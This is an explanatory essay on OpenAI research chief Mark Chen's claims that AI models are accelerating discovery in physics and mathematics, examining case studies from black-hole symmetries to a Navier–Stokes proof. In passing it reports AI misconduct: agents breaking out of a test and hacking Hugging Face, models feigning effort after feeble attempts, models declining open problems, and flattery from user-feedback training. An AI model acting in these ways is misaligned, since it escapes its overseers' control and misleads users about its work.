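# Mark Chen on AI accelerating scientific discovery

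## What Mark Chen has claimed, and his reasons

Mark Chen is the chief research officer of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Since 2025 he has said publicly that the company's models are beginning to produce new results in mathematics and physics, and that other sciences will follow. He has held his post since March 2025 and sets the direction of OpenAI's research with Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist. He earned a degree at MIT, worked for some years as a high-frequency trader and joined OpenAI in 2018, when it had about 20 staff. He also helps coach the US team at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. In Core Memory's podcast interview *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (December 2025), he said that he and Pachocki review about 300 research projects every month or two, rank them and allocate computing power accordingly.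 His forecasts about science therefore partly describe research he intends to support, and they concern a product that OpenAI sells.

### How a reasoning model learns

Developers train a language model by showing it an enormous quantity of writing and adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts each next piece of a word well. The resulting model contains a great deal of knowledge but answers at once. A reasoning model is a language model trained further to work through a problem in many written steps before it answers. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024 and the more capable o3 in 2025. In August 2025 it released GPT-5, which combined quick answers and long reasoning in one system.

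In a podcast episode that OpenAI (2025) released on 1 July, Chen used a crossword to explain how reasoning models differ from other models. A solver tries a word, checks whether the row agrees with the columns, and backtracks to try another if it doesn't. A reasoning model does something similar in writing. The extra steps take time and computing power, but they are worthwhile on problems where the first idea is usually wrong.

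Models pick up this habit largely through reinforcement learning. Developers give a model problems whose answers they can check, such as a calculation with a known result or a program that has to pass certain tests. The model makes many attempts at each problem, and a grader, often another program, scores them. Training then makes the steps in high-scoring attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. After many problems, the model more often checks its work and abandons approaches that aren't working, though nobody wrote rules telling it to.

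Reinforcement learning depends on how a model's answers are scored. Earlier in the same OpenAI episode, Chen said the company also trains its models on users' thumbs up, and that giving this signal too much weight makes a model flatter users. Mathematics and programming suit reinforcement learning because a proof or a program is either right or wrong. In Latent Space's *OpenAI’s Research Playbook* (2026), an interview he gave in June, Chen named creative writing as the opposite case, since two experts can disagree wildly about the same piece. Reinforcement learning works least well where people find the work hard to grade.

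### What he said, and when

In December 2024 Chen appeared at an OpenAI forum with Terence Tao, a UCLA mathematician and Fields Medal winner. In one of their early conversations, Tao compared OpenAI's models to a very ineffective graduate student, and Chen later said he didn't blame Tao.

In July 2025, the host of the OpenAI podcast asked Chen what would surprise people most over the next year to 18 months. Chen answered that it would be the number of research results "powered even in some small way" by AI models. That forecast is hard to get wrong, because "some small way" is a very low bar. He said physicists were already using o3 "almost as a subroutine", handing it a sub-problem, such as an expression they could not simplify, and then carrying on with the paper. He expected progress in physics and mathematics to accelerate.

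In September, Chen and Pachocki gave a joint interview to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published as a16z's *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Researching* (2025). One of them went further than the earlier claim, saying that mathematicians and physicists who tried GPT-5 had seen it discover "some non-trivial new mathematics", though perhaps nothing very complicated, and that it could do what might take one of their students months. The published transcript labels both guests "Mark Chen", so it doesn't show which of them said this.

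On the Core Memory podcast of 1 December 2025, Chen went further, saying that GPT-5 Pro, a version of GPT-5 that reasons for longer, had brought "an inflection point in frontier research". His evidence was a physicist friend's half-hour trial of the model. He expected such moments to keep coming in mathematics, biology and materials science.

Chen was more guarded three months later, when he spoke with Tao on 4 March 2026 at the Institute for Pure and Applied Mathematics (IPAM) in Los Angeles. In IPAM's recording, *Terence Tao and Mark Chen* (2026), he said the ambition was to push the frontier of science. Models could now attempt that work, he said, and the trend was strong, but "it's not there yet". He added that young amateurs were solving open problems with AI, though these might not be very significant leaps. In the closing exchange, included in OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026), he said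 he hoped for really big breakthroughs in mathematics, physics or biology, which suggests he thought they had not yet come.

By 25 June, Chen had dropped the hedge. He told Latent Space that models had become much better at discovering new theorems and that this was "no longer a surprise". He said people at OpenAI almost took it for granted.

Chen gave one substantial interview the following autumn, mostly about something else. He spoke to MIT Technology Review in London two months after OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to the summary in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), dated 30 September, Chen said that it was time to deliver AI's benefits in drug discovery, materials and other scientific applications, and to make them less abstract so that people would believe in them. Earlier he had reported a trend, but now he presented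 science as the benefit of a technology whose risks had just become visible. He had so far cited no results in the fields he gave as examples.

### Three claims in one

Chen makes three claims that need different evidence: that models save experts time, that they find novel results, and that they do research alone. He sometimes moves between these claims without distinguishing them. In the a16z interview, the remark about new mathematics comes right before the remark about months of a student's work. Saving time and finding something new are separate achievements, since a model can save months by redoing a published calculation, or find a new result that an expert would have reached in an afternoon.

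The claim about time is the easiest to believe. Tao, who has no product to sell, said at the IPAM event that AI had overtaken traditional methods of searching the literature and that he handed it small lemmas he couldn't be bothered to work out with pen and paper. He had not yet found it useful "at the deepest level" of solving a problem. The broader figures come from OpenAI, which sells the tool. *Science at the Frontier*, its November 2026 report on more than 1,800 scientists who used ChatGPT, found that 68% had used it to develop research ideas and 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. But people who already use a tool are likely to think well of it, and their expectations don't measure hours saved. A proper measurement would also have to subtract the time scientists spend checking the output.

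Even when a result astonishes an expert, someone must check the argument and then search the literature to establish that it is true and previously unknown. Chen's claim had outside support by March 2026. Tao, who tracks AI's progress on the Erdős problems (more than a thousand questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős), estimated that AI had solved perhaps 20 or 30 of them with little human supervision. Hardly anyone had worked on most of the problems it solved.

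Chen describes research done by AI alone as still to come. In the June interview with Latent Space, he predicted that models will eventually carry out research from end to end, and that human researchers will then be valued more for their ideas. He said the world was "getting closer and closer" to models that come up with more of the innovations themselves, and called self-sustained research a goal. OpenAI's corporate statements that September described what its systems could already do. In *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, the Engadget reporter Jackson Chen (2026) wrote that the company had announced a system able to do useful research tasks under human direction. In *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, Kahn (2026) reported its statement that AI agents now do three days' work for every day worked by its human researchers.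 Neither statement describes research without people, because the first system works under human direction and the second figure measures the volume of work, which can be high while humans still decide what the work is for.

### The argument

Chen expects models that help with a sub-problem in 2025 to go on to transform whole sciences. His argument has four premises, which he gave across several interviews.

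Chen bases his argument on the models' contest results. He recalled at IPAM that at the time of his early conversations with Tao, the models performed at roughly bronze-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. By the summer of 2025, they were at gold-medal level across high-school mathematics and programming. In competitive programming for adults, they had climbed from about hundredth place to second in a year. In the a16z interview, he argued that contests are "real world markers for success in future research", because many of the world's best researchers once did well in them.

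Chen's next reason is that the tests people write for models are no longer hard enough to measure progress. When a model already scores 96% on an exam, its developers learn little from a rise to 98%. In June Chen spoke of an "evals crisis" (an eval is a test of what a model can do), and in March he concluded that "doing science is the eval now". Unsolved problems make good tests because they have no answer key that could have leaked into the training data, and a correct solution is worth having whatever it shows about the model. Tao remarked that mathematics is also a cheap place to fail, and Chen eagerly agreed. He explained that OpenAI's inner goal is to use AI to build stronger AI, but one badly chosen experiment in that work wastes a lot of money, so mathematics and physics are safer fields to push on first.

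This kind of test works only where someone can check the answer. Chen's example of an unmistakable breakthrough was a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Science Blog to Showcase AI-Driven Discoveries* (2026) recounts that half a year later an internal OpenAI system produced a proof addressing that problem. But Chen said he would not know how to verify a model's claim to the next breakthrough in machine learning, and that only time would tell. In Tao's view, the amount of AI that people can usefully employ before the output becomes "slop" is roughly proportional to how strictly they check it.

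The third premise is that models can work unaided for increasingly long periods. Chen told the IPAM audience that a year earlier they could work for only minutes before they made something up or failed, and that fewer mistakes now made longer jobs possible. If a model makes a fatal error at each step with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, it completes *n* steps with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At an error rate of 1%, it has an even chance of completing about 69 steps. At 0.5%, the figure is about 138, so halving the error rate, a gain of only half a percentage point in accuracy, doubles the length of the job. Real models do better or worse than this, depending on whether they catch their own mistakes, and Chen and Pachocki both stress the ability to notice a failed approach and try another.

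The last premise extends the argument beyond mathematics. Chen said in March that OpenAI chose to develop reasoning in ordinary language because it wants a general skill that will carry over to fields such as biology. A system confined to a formal language might keep applying a fixed set of known techniques, whereas ordinary language lets a model express new ones. This explains why the skill could transfer, but doesn't show that it does. It also fits poorly with Chen's observation that reinforcement learning is weakest where people find the work hard to grade, since he admits that in biology even the meaning of "breakthrough" is fuzzy.

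### From contests to research

The inference from contests is the part of the argument most open to attack. At the informatics olympiad, contestants have five hours to solve three problems on each of two days. The organisers have chosen the problems, know they can be solved and have a way to mark the solutions. Tao lists more steps in mathematical research: finding a problem, generating strategies, choosing among them, carrying one out, verifying the result and communicating it. A contest tests the middle steps, while the organisers handle those at either end.

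Knowing that an answer exists matters to models as well as to people. Chen told the IPAM audience that a model faced with too hard a problem will often make a few feeble attempts, stop, and then write as if it had tried hard. OpenAI has to apply a lot of the right kind of reinforcement learning to prevent this. Tao had seen the same behavior with Erdős problems. A model would look the problem up, find it listed as open and decline to try, so users began forbidding it to use the internet and telling it that the problem was easy. The a16z interview names persistence as a key trait of a great researcher. Persistence and a talent for contests may well come together in a human prodigy, but these models had the talent without much persistence.

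Chen's remark that many great researchers won medals also leaves open how many medallists become good researchers, and it is even weaker evidence about a machine that reached its score by another route. Chen gave an example of this difference on Core Memory, where he recalled an olympiad problem called "Message". It was so unlike standard exercises that he expected the models to fail, but it proved one of the easier ones for them. He took this as good news, since a partner who finds different things easy is useful. But it also means that a contest score doesn't carry the same information about a model as about a teenager.

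In the same interview he mentioned a small puzzle that no model had solved. The task is to pick one of 42 values with equal probability, using only random generators that each pick uniformly from a prime number of values, where the prime is below 42. The goal is to call the generators as few times as possible on average. Three calls suffice, using the primes 2, 3 and 7, because their product is 42. Two calls are nearly always enough, because two draws from 41 values give 1,681 equally likely combinations. Of these, 1,680 divide evenly into 42 groups, so only one combination requires starting over. The models came close to the best method, at a time when their programming results were near the best in the world.

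Training can also inflate the scores. According to the a16z interview, developers can now pick a domain and use reinforcement learning to make a model expert in it, which produces superb results on some tests without the same gain elsewhere. Chen calls the crude version "benchmaxing", which means drilling a model on questions very similar to those on the test. He recommends that separate teams write the tests and train the models.

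The best reply to all this, also from the a16z interview, is that a problem that takes years differs in kind from one that takes an hour, even when both are well defined. Someone trying to prove one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar prize for each, has to work out which branches of mathematics might be relevant, whether physics offers a hint and which smaller results to prove first. Solving such a problem therefore involves choosing questions, and a model that succeeds must have learned to choose them. Events have favoured this view. Within about 15 months of the gold-medal summer, OpenAI's systems were producing research-level proofs, so it would have been badly wrong to dismiss the contest results as irrelevant to research mathematics. This was not a clean test, because the later models were different and had further training, but progress went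 in the direction that Chen and Pachocki predicted.

The reply addresses the questions that arise within a problem, but not how the problem is chosen. Mathematicians selected the Millennium problems in 2000 because they judged them important. OpenAI relied on the same kind of judgement in 2026. Chen told the IPAM audience that the company had brought in expert physicists to draw up a programme of important questions that looked within AI's reach. When OpenAI released three major results that October, its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* described the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups of specialists to work out what the results meant.

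## A physicist's test of GPT-5 Pro

Chen offered one story as evidence for an inflection point in research. He told Core Memory that three days after GPT-5 Pro launched, he met a physicist friend who had found the models "cute but not super useful". Chen challenged him to try something ambitious. The friend gave the model his latest paper, and it "thought for 30 minutes and just got it". Chen compared the friend's reaction to Lee Sedol's at "move 37, move 38".

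In March 2016 Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, lost a five-game match to AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind. Commentators at first took AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game for a mistake. AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human playing it at about 1 in 10,000. Lee took more than ten minutes to reply, and he lost the game. Chen said in the same interview that the match had inspired him to take up AI, because the program seemed to have done something creative. His comparison describes a shaken expert well, but it fits what the machines did less well, because AlphaGo played a move that experts would have rejected, while GPT-5 Pro gave an answer that an expert had already published.

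The friend, whom Chen didn't name, was almost certainly Alex Lupsasca, who studies black holes at Vanderbilt University. In OpenAI's *How AI is accelerating scientific discovery today and what's ahead* (2025), a podcast episode released 11 days before Chen's interview, Lupsasca said that Chen had challenged him to give the model a hard problem, and that he chose the subject of a paper he had posted in June. He said the test was why he joined OpenAI. According to Axios' *OpenAI hires black hole physicist in broader science push* (2025), he was the first recruit to OpenAI for Science, a group led by the company's vice-president Kevin Weil. The main source on the test is therefore an OpenAI employee, though his account is less favorable to the model than Chen's.

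### The question about black holes

The Moon's pull raises tides on the Earth, and physicists describe how much a body deforms under such a pull with figures called Love numbers. For black holes in Einstein's theory of gravity, these are zero. Lupsasca (2025), in *Why there is no Love in black holes*, explained this by finding new symmetries in the equation for a steady field around a rotating black hole. In its simplest form, the equation is

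∂/∂*r* [Δ ∂*ψ*/∂*r*] + ∂/∂*x* [(1 − *x*²) ∂*ψ*/∂*x*] = 0, where Δ = *r*² − 2*Mr* + *a*².

Here *ψ* is the field, *r* the distance from the centre, *x* the cosine of the angle from the axis, *M* the black hole's mass and *a* its spin per unit of mass.

A symmetry of an equation is a rule that turns any solution into another solution. In empty space, for example, sliding a solution along the axis or stretching it gives another solution. Lupsasca found that the black-hole equation has counterparts of both these symmetries and of a third, less familiar one. The symmetries sort the solutions into two families, one describing the pull from outside and the other describing the black hole's response. Because no symmetry turns a member of one family into a member of the other, he concluded that the pull produces no response.

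### What happened in the test

Lupsasca recorded the prompts and times in his section of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, a collection of case studies by Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025). He gave GPT-5 Pro the equation and asked for its symmetries, without saying that it had any. After 5 minutes 13 seconds, the model wrongly answered that the equation had only trivial symmetries. Lupsasca told the OpenAI podcast that Chen was "visibly crestfallen". Chen suggested an easier question, so Lupsasca opened a new conversation and set *M* and *a* to zero, which removes the black hole and leaves the equation for empty space. The model found all the symmetries in 10 minutes 27 seconds. Chen then suggested asking the original question again in the same conversation, and the model gave the complete answer after 18 minutes 9 seconds.

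The two successful runs add up to 28 minutes 36 seconds, which is presumably the half hour Chen mentioned. Chen was in the room when the model failed and suggested the workaround, but he left both out of his story. He also said that the friend gave the model his paper, but by Lupsasca's account he gave it only the equation. That slip matters because the paper contains the answer.

OpenAI Academy's *How Alex Lupsasca learned to trust AI for real physics* (2026) also omits details. It says the model succeeded in about 18 minutes with "minimal guidance", and mentions neither the failure nor the easier problem. Latent Space's *Doing Vibe Physics* mentions both but gives the time as 11 minutes. That figure probably comes from an earlier episode, in which o3 Pro took 11 minutes to sum a series for Lupsasca using an identity from a 1950s Norwegian journal, but got the final answer wrong by a stray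 factor.

The result had been public for about two months when Lupsasca ran the test. Bubeck and colleagues say the model had no access to his paper, and the model's failure at the first attempt suggests that it had not memorised the result. But *Hidden Symmetry of Vanishing Love* (Charalambous, Dubovsky and Ivanov, 2021) had already used an approximate symmetry of the same mathematical type to explain the zero Love numbers. Lupsasca also notes that, as he was finishing his own work, another physicist, Penna, independently released similar results for the simplest case, the one Lupsasca later gave to GPT-5 Pro. The model could have learned what sort of answer to expect without having seen the exact formulas.

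The easier problem was also a much bigger hint than it sounds. Lupsasca's paper shows that the black-hole equation and the empty-space equation are the same equation in different coordinates. Replacing the distance from the axis with √((1 − *x*²)Δ) and the height along it with (*r* − *M*)*x* turns the empty-space equation and its symmetries into the black-hole versions. Anyone who has solved the easier problem needs only this substitution to solve the hard one. But finding the substitution takes skill. Lupsasca himself first obtained the symmetries by a "very tedious" computer-assisted calculation and saw the simpler route in retrospect. On the podcast, he defended the hint as the obvious warm-up and said he had begun with empty space himself.

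### Rediscovery and discovery

Bubeck and colleagues file the test under "independent rediscovery", and that is the right name for it, because the answer was already public.

One reply is that the publication date doesn't affect the model's ability. If Lupsasca had asked the same question that spring and received the same answer, it would have been a discovery. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, makes this argument about his own test in the same collection. He gave GPT-5 Pro the first version of a mathematics paper to see whether it could reach the improved theorem in the second, and it got about halfway. He says a model that can do this could have sped up the original work. Questions with known answers also make better tests, because researchers can check the model's answers.

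This is right about the model but leaves out the user. Lupsasca knew that "no symmetries" was wrong, though in the spring he might have believed it and moved on. A user can easily check a proposed symmetry by applying it to a solution and seeing whether the result still solves the equation, but a bare statement that no symmetries exist gives them nothing to try. Weil described the general problem on the OpenAI podcast. If a model solves a problem on 5% of attempts, a user needs 14 attempts for a better than even chance of at least one success, and most people will have decided by then that the problem is too hard for it. Lupsasca hopes that future models will think of the warm-up problem themselves.

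Lupsasca had also picked an equation he knew had interesting symmetries, so the model didn't have to find a promising question. One success also doesn't establish a success rate, and OpenAI's *Early experiments in accelerating science with GPT‑5* (2025) describes its case studies as curated illustrations and "not a systematic sample". The result was still considerable for August 2025. Lupsasca put the calculation at the edge of his own abilities, and with one well-chosen hint the model did it in under half an hour. That supports Chen's claim that models save experts time, but not his claim about new results.

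### The gluon formula

Lupsasca was again involved in such a case in February 2026, this time concerning gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists calculate the probability of a collision's outcome from a quantity called an amplitude. Each gluon has positive or negative helicity, depending on how its spin is oriented. Textbook arguments implied that, in the simplest approximation, the amplitude is zero if exactly one gluon has negative helicity and three or more have positive helicity.

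In the textbook argument, physicists choose a description in which the polarizations of all *n* gluons are at right angles to one another, so each has to pair with a momentum for the amplitude to be nonzero. The calculation supplies at most *n* − 2 momenta, too few to pair with every polarization. But Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026), in *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, point out that this description breaks down when the momenta line up in a way they call half-collinear, and the amplitude can then be nonzero. For real momenta, this alignment requires a spacetime with two dimensions of time, which theorists use as a mathematical setting, so the formula doesn't predict a collision anyone could stage in a laboratory.

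Andrew Strominger of Harvard, Lupsasca's former supervisor, already suspected this, as did David Skinner and Alfredo Guevara. They had worked out the amplitudes by hand for up to six gluons, and the expressions have one term for three gluons, two for four, eight for five and 32 for six. They had tried ChatGPT the previous spring, but Strominger says in Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) that "it just fumbled".

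GPT-5.2 Pro got further. For the special case in which one negative gluon decays into *n* − 1 positive ones, it simplified the expressions, spotted a pattern and proposed a formula for every *n*. The formula is a product of *n* − 2 factors (four for six gluons), each of the form ½(*s* + *t*), where *s* and *t* are each +1 or −1 depending on the momenta. Each factor, and therefore the product, is −1, 0 or 1.

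An internal OpenAI model then ran for about 12 hours, reached the same formula and proved it. The published proof starts from a standard recursion, which builds large amplitudes out of smaller ones, and shows that in this special case all but one of the contributions vanish and the remaining one can be rewritten as the formula. Weil (2026) said in an IPAM lecture, *AI for Mathematical and Scientific Discovery*, that the proof was finished before the plane bringing Strominger and his colleagues to OpenAI landed. They spent the week checking it instead. They confirmed by hand that the formula satisfies the recursion, and that it behaves as a theorem by Steven Weinberg requires when one gluon's energy falls to zero.

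The result was novel, and the model made the central guess. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic accepts both points in *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026), but adds that physicists had supplied the problem and the insight about where to look, an insight that goes back to earlier work by Edward Witten and others. It is hard to say whether the physicists would have found the formula anyway. Strominger thought that they might have found a trick the next day, or "maybe we'd have never gotten it".

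Other physicists have been positive about the paper. In OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026), Nima Arkani-Hamed of the Institute for Advanced Study said he had been curious about these processes for about 15 years. He had long suspected that computers might automate the search for simple formulas, and thought this example especially well suited to AI. Nathaniel Craig of the University of California, Santa Barbara, called the paper "journal-level research". OpenAI chose which comments to print. The Columbia mathematician Peter Woit mentions in *AI and Chiral Fermions* that Craig has since taken a one-year visiting position at the company.

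A better sign is that specialists have begun to use the result. *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (2026), a technical paper from August, repeats the textbook argument that such amplitudes vanish, then notes the recently found exceptions in the half-collinear regime. That is about the right weight to give the discovery, which corrects a general rule in a special setting. Guevara and colleagues themselves say that the role of these amplitudes in the wider theory "remains to be understood".

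The group soon extended the work to gravitons, the hypothetical carriers of gravity, in *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026). According to Latent Space, ChatGPT produced 110 pages of calculations in about a day, largely by suggesting next steps that Lupsasca agreed to. The physicists then needed three weeks to check them.

### Hsu's paper and Oppenheim's objection

Chen had also promoted a physics paper that fared much worse. In late 2025 Stephen Hsu of Michigan State University published an article in *Physics Letters B* and credited GPT-5 with its main idea. Chen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, drew attention to it in posts. *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a rebuttal by the University College London physicist Jonathan Oppenheim, cites their posts.

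In ordinary quantum mechanics, the law that governs how a system changes doesn't depend on the system's state. Theorists call this property linearity, and some have wondered whether nature departs from it slightly. Hsu (2025), in *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics*, asked whether nonlinear versions can be consistent with relativity. GPT-5 proposed a test using two points so far apart that light cannot pass between them in time. If relativity holds, moving the state forward at one point and then the other should give the same result in either order.

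Oppenheim found that this test picks out the wrong property. It separates local theories, whose energy is a sum of contributions from single points, from nonlocal ones, and takes no notice of linearity:

| | Linear theory | Nonlinear theory |
|---|---|---|
| Local | passes | passes, but conflicts with relativity |
| Nonlocal | fails | fails |

The top right-hand entry is the damaging one, because Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski had exposed that conflict 35 years earlier. Suppose Alice and Bob share two particles whose spins are always opposite, and the law governing Bob's particle depends on its average expected spin. That average starts at zero. When Alice measures her particle and finds its spin up, the average for Bob's becomes −1, so the law for his particle changes at once, however far away he is. GPT-5's test misses this because it leaves out the effect of a measurement on linked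 particles.

The mistake was hard to see. In his blog post *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025), Oppenheim at first called the paper unnecessary but said he had no reason to think it wrong, and he added the charge of an error in an update. He also reports that GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro all missed the error when he asked them to review the paper.

Hsu replied under the post that his conditions might be more powerful than Oppenheim thought, and that they rule out one recent nonlinear model whose creators believe it escapes the older objection. In *AI's First Physics Paper*, the physicist Nirmalya Kajuri found the central idea neat and said he would have been impressed if a graduate student had suggested it, but he agreed that the paper had problems and saw blind spots about earlier work. *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"* (2026), a formal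 reply, rejects Hsu's central claim on different grounds and argues that the modified equation does satisfy the condition. The critics thus disagree about the physics, though neither accepts Hsu's argument.

As a precaution, Hsu has one model propose an idea and a second check it, according to The Decoder's *Physicist Steve Hsu publishes research built around a core idea generated by GPT-5*. He compares working with AI to collaborating with a "brilliant but unreliable genius" whose errors experts can miss. The gluon team had an easier task because they could check their formula with a standard recursion, while Hsu had no such calculation for checking whether GPT-5's test answered the question he had asked.

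## Mathematics: from small new results to famous open problems

Chen has referred to new mathematical results that people had seen "on Twitter" in 2025, without naming them. He probably meant the result of a test that Sébastien Bubeck ran with two versions of a mathematics paper and posted that August. The paper is about gradient descent, the most basic method of finding the lowest point of a function. The method consists of repeatedly measuring the slope and taking a step downhill. The length of each step is the slope multiplied by a fixed number *η*, the step size. If the function is bowl-shaped and its slope changes at a rate of at most *L*, the method works for any *η* below 2/*L*.

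Barzilai, Shamir and Zamani (2025), in *Are Convex Optimization Curves Convex?*, asked whether each step also lowers the function by no more than the one before. This matters because people tend to stop when progress levels off, and they would miss any large drop still to come. Such drops can happen, for example with the function that equals *x*²/2 up to *x* = 1 and continues as the straight line *x* − ½, so that *L* = 1. With a step size of 1.8, gradient descent moves from −1.8 to 1.44 and then to −0.36. The first step lowers the function by 0.68 and the second by 0.88. In the first version of the paper, Barzilai and Shamir proved that a step can't lower the function by more than the previous one for step sizes up to 1/*L*, but can for step sizes above 1.75/*L*. They left the range between them undecided.

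GPT-5 Pro was given that first version and returned a correct proof for step sizes up to 1.5/*L* after 17 and a half minutes. By then the paper had a second version, with Zamani as an added author, which establishes 1.75/*L* as the exact limit. The model's proof compares only neighbouring points on the path. It shows that the first gain exceeds the second by at least (3/(2*L*) − *η*) times the squared change in slope. That factor is negative once *η* exceeds 1.5/*L*, so the proof no longer works. Barzilai and colleagues added an inequality that links the first point directly to the third, and weighted the inequalities so that the awkward terms cancel. The corresponding factor in their proof is 7/(8*L*) − *η*/2, which is not negative for step sizes up to 1.75/*L*.

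Bubeck estimated that some experts could have found the model's improvement in hours and most would have needed a few days. Ernest Ryu, a mathematician in the same field, thought an experienced PhD student could have done it in a few hours. The proof was new, but people had already proved a better bound, 1.75/*L*, so the model had only partly rediscovered a known result. OpenAI's internal models, which could run for hours, later derived the better bound from the question alone. Ryu later used GPT-5 in his own research, where he had to discard its bad ideas quickly. He told OpenAI that it would "propose something completely out of the blue".

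### The Erdős problems

In October 2025 Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems and made progress on 11 more. He later deleted the post. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* quotes Thomas Bloom, the University of Manchester mathematician who runs the website that lists the problems, calling the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found published papers that already solved the problems. Bloom had listed them as open because he didn't know of those papers.

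Olson (2025) wrote in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* that the model had simply scraped answers off the internet and regurgitated them. This is a fair criticism of Weil's post, but it undervalues the search. A paper can settle one of Erdős's questions without mentioning him, in the vocabulary of another field, so a keyword search will miss it. Bubeck and colleagues say that GPT-5 searches by concept, and they count this among its greatest strengths. The search also served Bloom's purpose. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), he hoped that modern techniques would clear up the obscure problems and leave a core of difficult ones to mark the limits of what mathematicians know.

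A month later, the same collection by Bubeck and colleagues included four new mathematical results that its human authors had checked, one of them from the Erdős list. The collection describes these contributions as "modest in scope but profound in implication", though at the time it was easier to defend calling them modest than calling them profound.

By March 2026 AI had gone from finding existing solutions to producing new ones, and Tao counted 20 or 30 neglected Erdős problems that it had solved. He said at IPAM that AI had "not really helped" with the Erdős problems that mathematicians had studied for decades, including some on which he has made only tiny progress. Amateurs were also solving neglected problems in those months, some of them without AI, which suggests that many of the problems were not very hard. Tao wanted mathematicians to publish long lists of questions they would like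 answered. He imagined that out of a hundred, AI might solve ten and a high-school student another five.

Progress also varied by subject. Bloom told Physics World that, as far as he knew, AI had done nothing interesting in category theory, the abstract study of mathematical structures and the relations between them. Much of the work in that field is finding the right definitions, and a good definition is harder to recognise than a correct proof.

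### First Proof and the unit distance problem

Chen and Tao also discussed First Proof, a test that 11 mathematicians set that February. They published ten questions from their own unpublished research and kept the answers encrypted for about a week, so no model could have read them. OpenAI posted attempts at all ten and at first thought six were probably right. After outside experts examined the attempts, it conceded that its answer to the second question was wrong, which left five. Its staff had sometimes told the model which approaches to try again, so the result doesn't measure what the model could do unaided.

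Tao thought some of the AI entries were terrible and some quite good. A couple differed from the organisers' own proofs, but nobody had an efficient way to judge how new or interesting each entry was. Chen suggested another version of the test, in which a model is trained only on what people knew up to a certain day, then tested on whether it finds what they discovered next. Testers wouldn't need secret answers, and they would know from the later discoveries what to look for.

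In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model solved one of the Erdős problems that mathematicians had studied hard. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with unit spacing, each interior point has four nearest neighbours, but 16 points lie at distance √65 from it, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². Shrinking the grid turns √65 into 1. Erdős used numbers that are sums of two squares in more and more ways to make the count grow slightly faster than *n*. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any positive *ε*, however small, the count stays below *n* to the power 1 + *ε* once *n* is large enough.

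The model disproved this by constructing, for infinitely many *n*, arrangements in which the number of pairs is at least *n* to the power 1 + *δ*, where *δ* is a fixed positive number. It replaced the number system behind the square grid with much larger ones from algebraic number theory. Two months earlier, Tao had said that AI had not helped with such problems. The result came between Chen's guarded remarks in March and his statement in June that new theorems were "no longer a surprise", and it may well explain the change.

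### Navier–Stokes

Four months later OpenAI announced the breakthrough that Chen had given as an example in March. The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid:

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* = *ν*∇²*u* − ∇*p* + *f*, with ∇·*u* = 0.

Here *u* is the fluid's velocity, *p* its pressure, *ν* its viscosity (internal friction) and *f* any outside force. The second equation means that the fluid cannot be compressed. Engineers use these equations to design aircraft, and forecasters use them to predict the weather. Mathematicians did not know whether a flow that starts smooth must stay smooth or can reach infinite speed somewhere in the fluid within a finite time, which is called a singularity or blow-up. Real fluids are made of molecules and cannot reach infinite speed, so the answer has no immediate practical use.

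The official prize problem consists of four statements, and a proof of any one of them settles it. Statements A and B say that with no outside force the flow always stays smooth, in unbounded space and in space that repeats periodically. C and D say that in those same settings a flow can break down under a smooth outside force. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, announced a proof of C and D. According to the abstract of OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, for every positive viscosity there is a flow that starts from rest and reaches unbounded velocity in finite time, while its kinetic energy stays bounded.

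Allowing a force makes the problem easier than the version most people have in mind. Scientific American calls the force an often-overlooked piece of the equations. Because A and B concern flows without a force, a proof of C and D leaves them open. In *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, on his blog What's new, Tao said that experts now widely expected blow-up with a smooth force, and that it should be possible without one too. OpenAI's proof therefore settles the problem as the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, stated it, but leaves open the famous question of whether a fluid can blow up without a force.

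Even so, the force does not make the problem easy. A mathematician can choose a flow that blows up, put it into the equation and define the force as whatever is left over, but that force usually blows up too. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, had come close to a solution. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, they stacked infinitely many smooth layers of flow into a cascade that ends in a singularity. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the sum of the forces was rough. In OpenAI's solution, a vortex spirals inward and stretches out like spaghetti, speeding up as it shrinks. Acceleration, pressure, viscosity and the transfer of momentum all become enormous, but they cancel so precisely that the remaining force is smooth.

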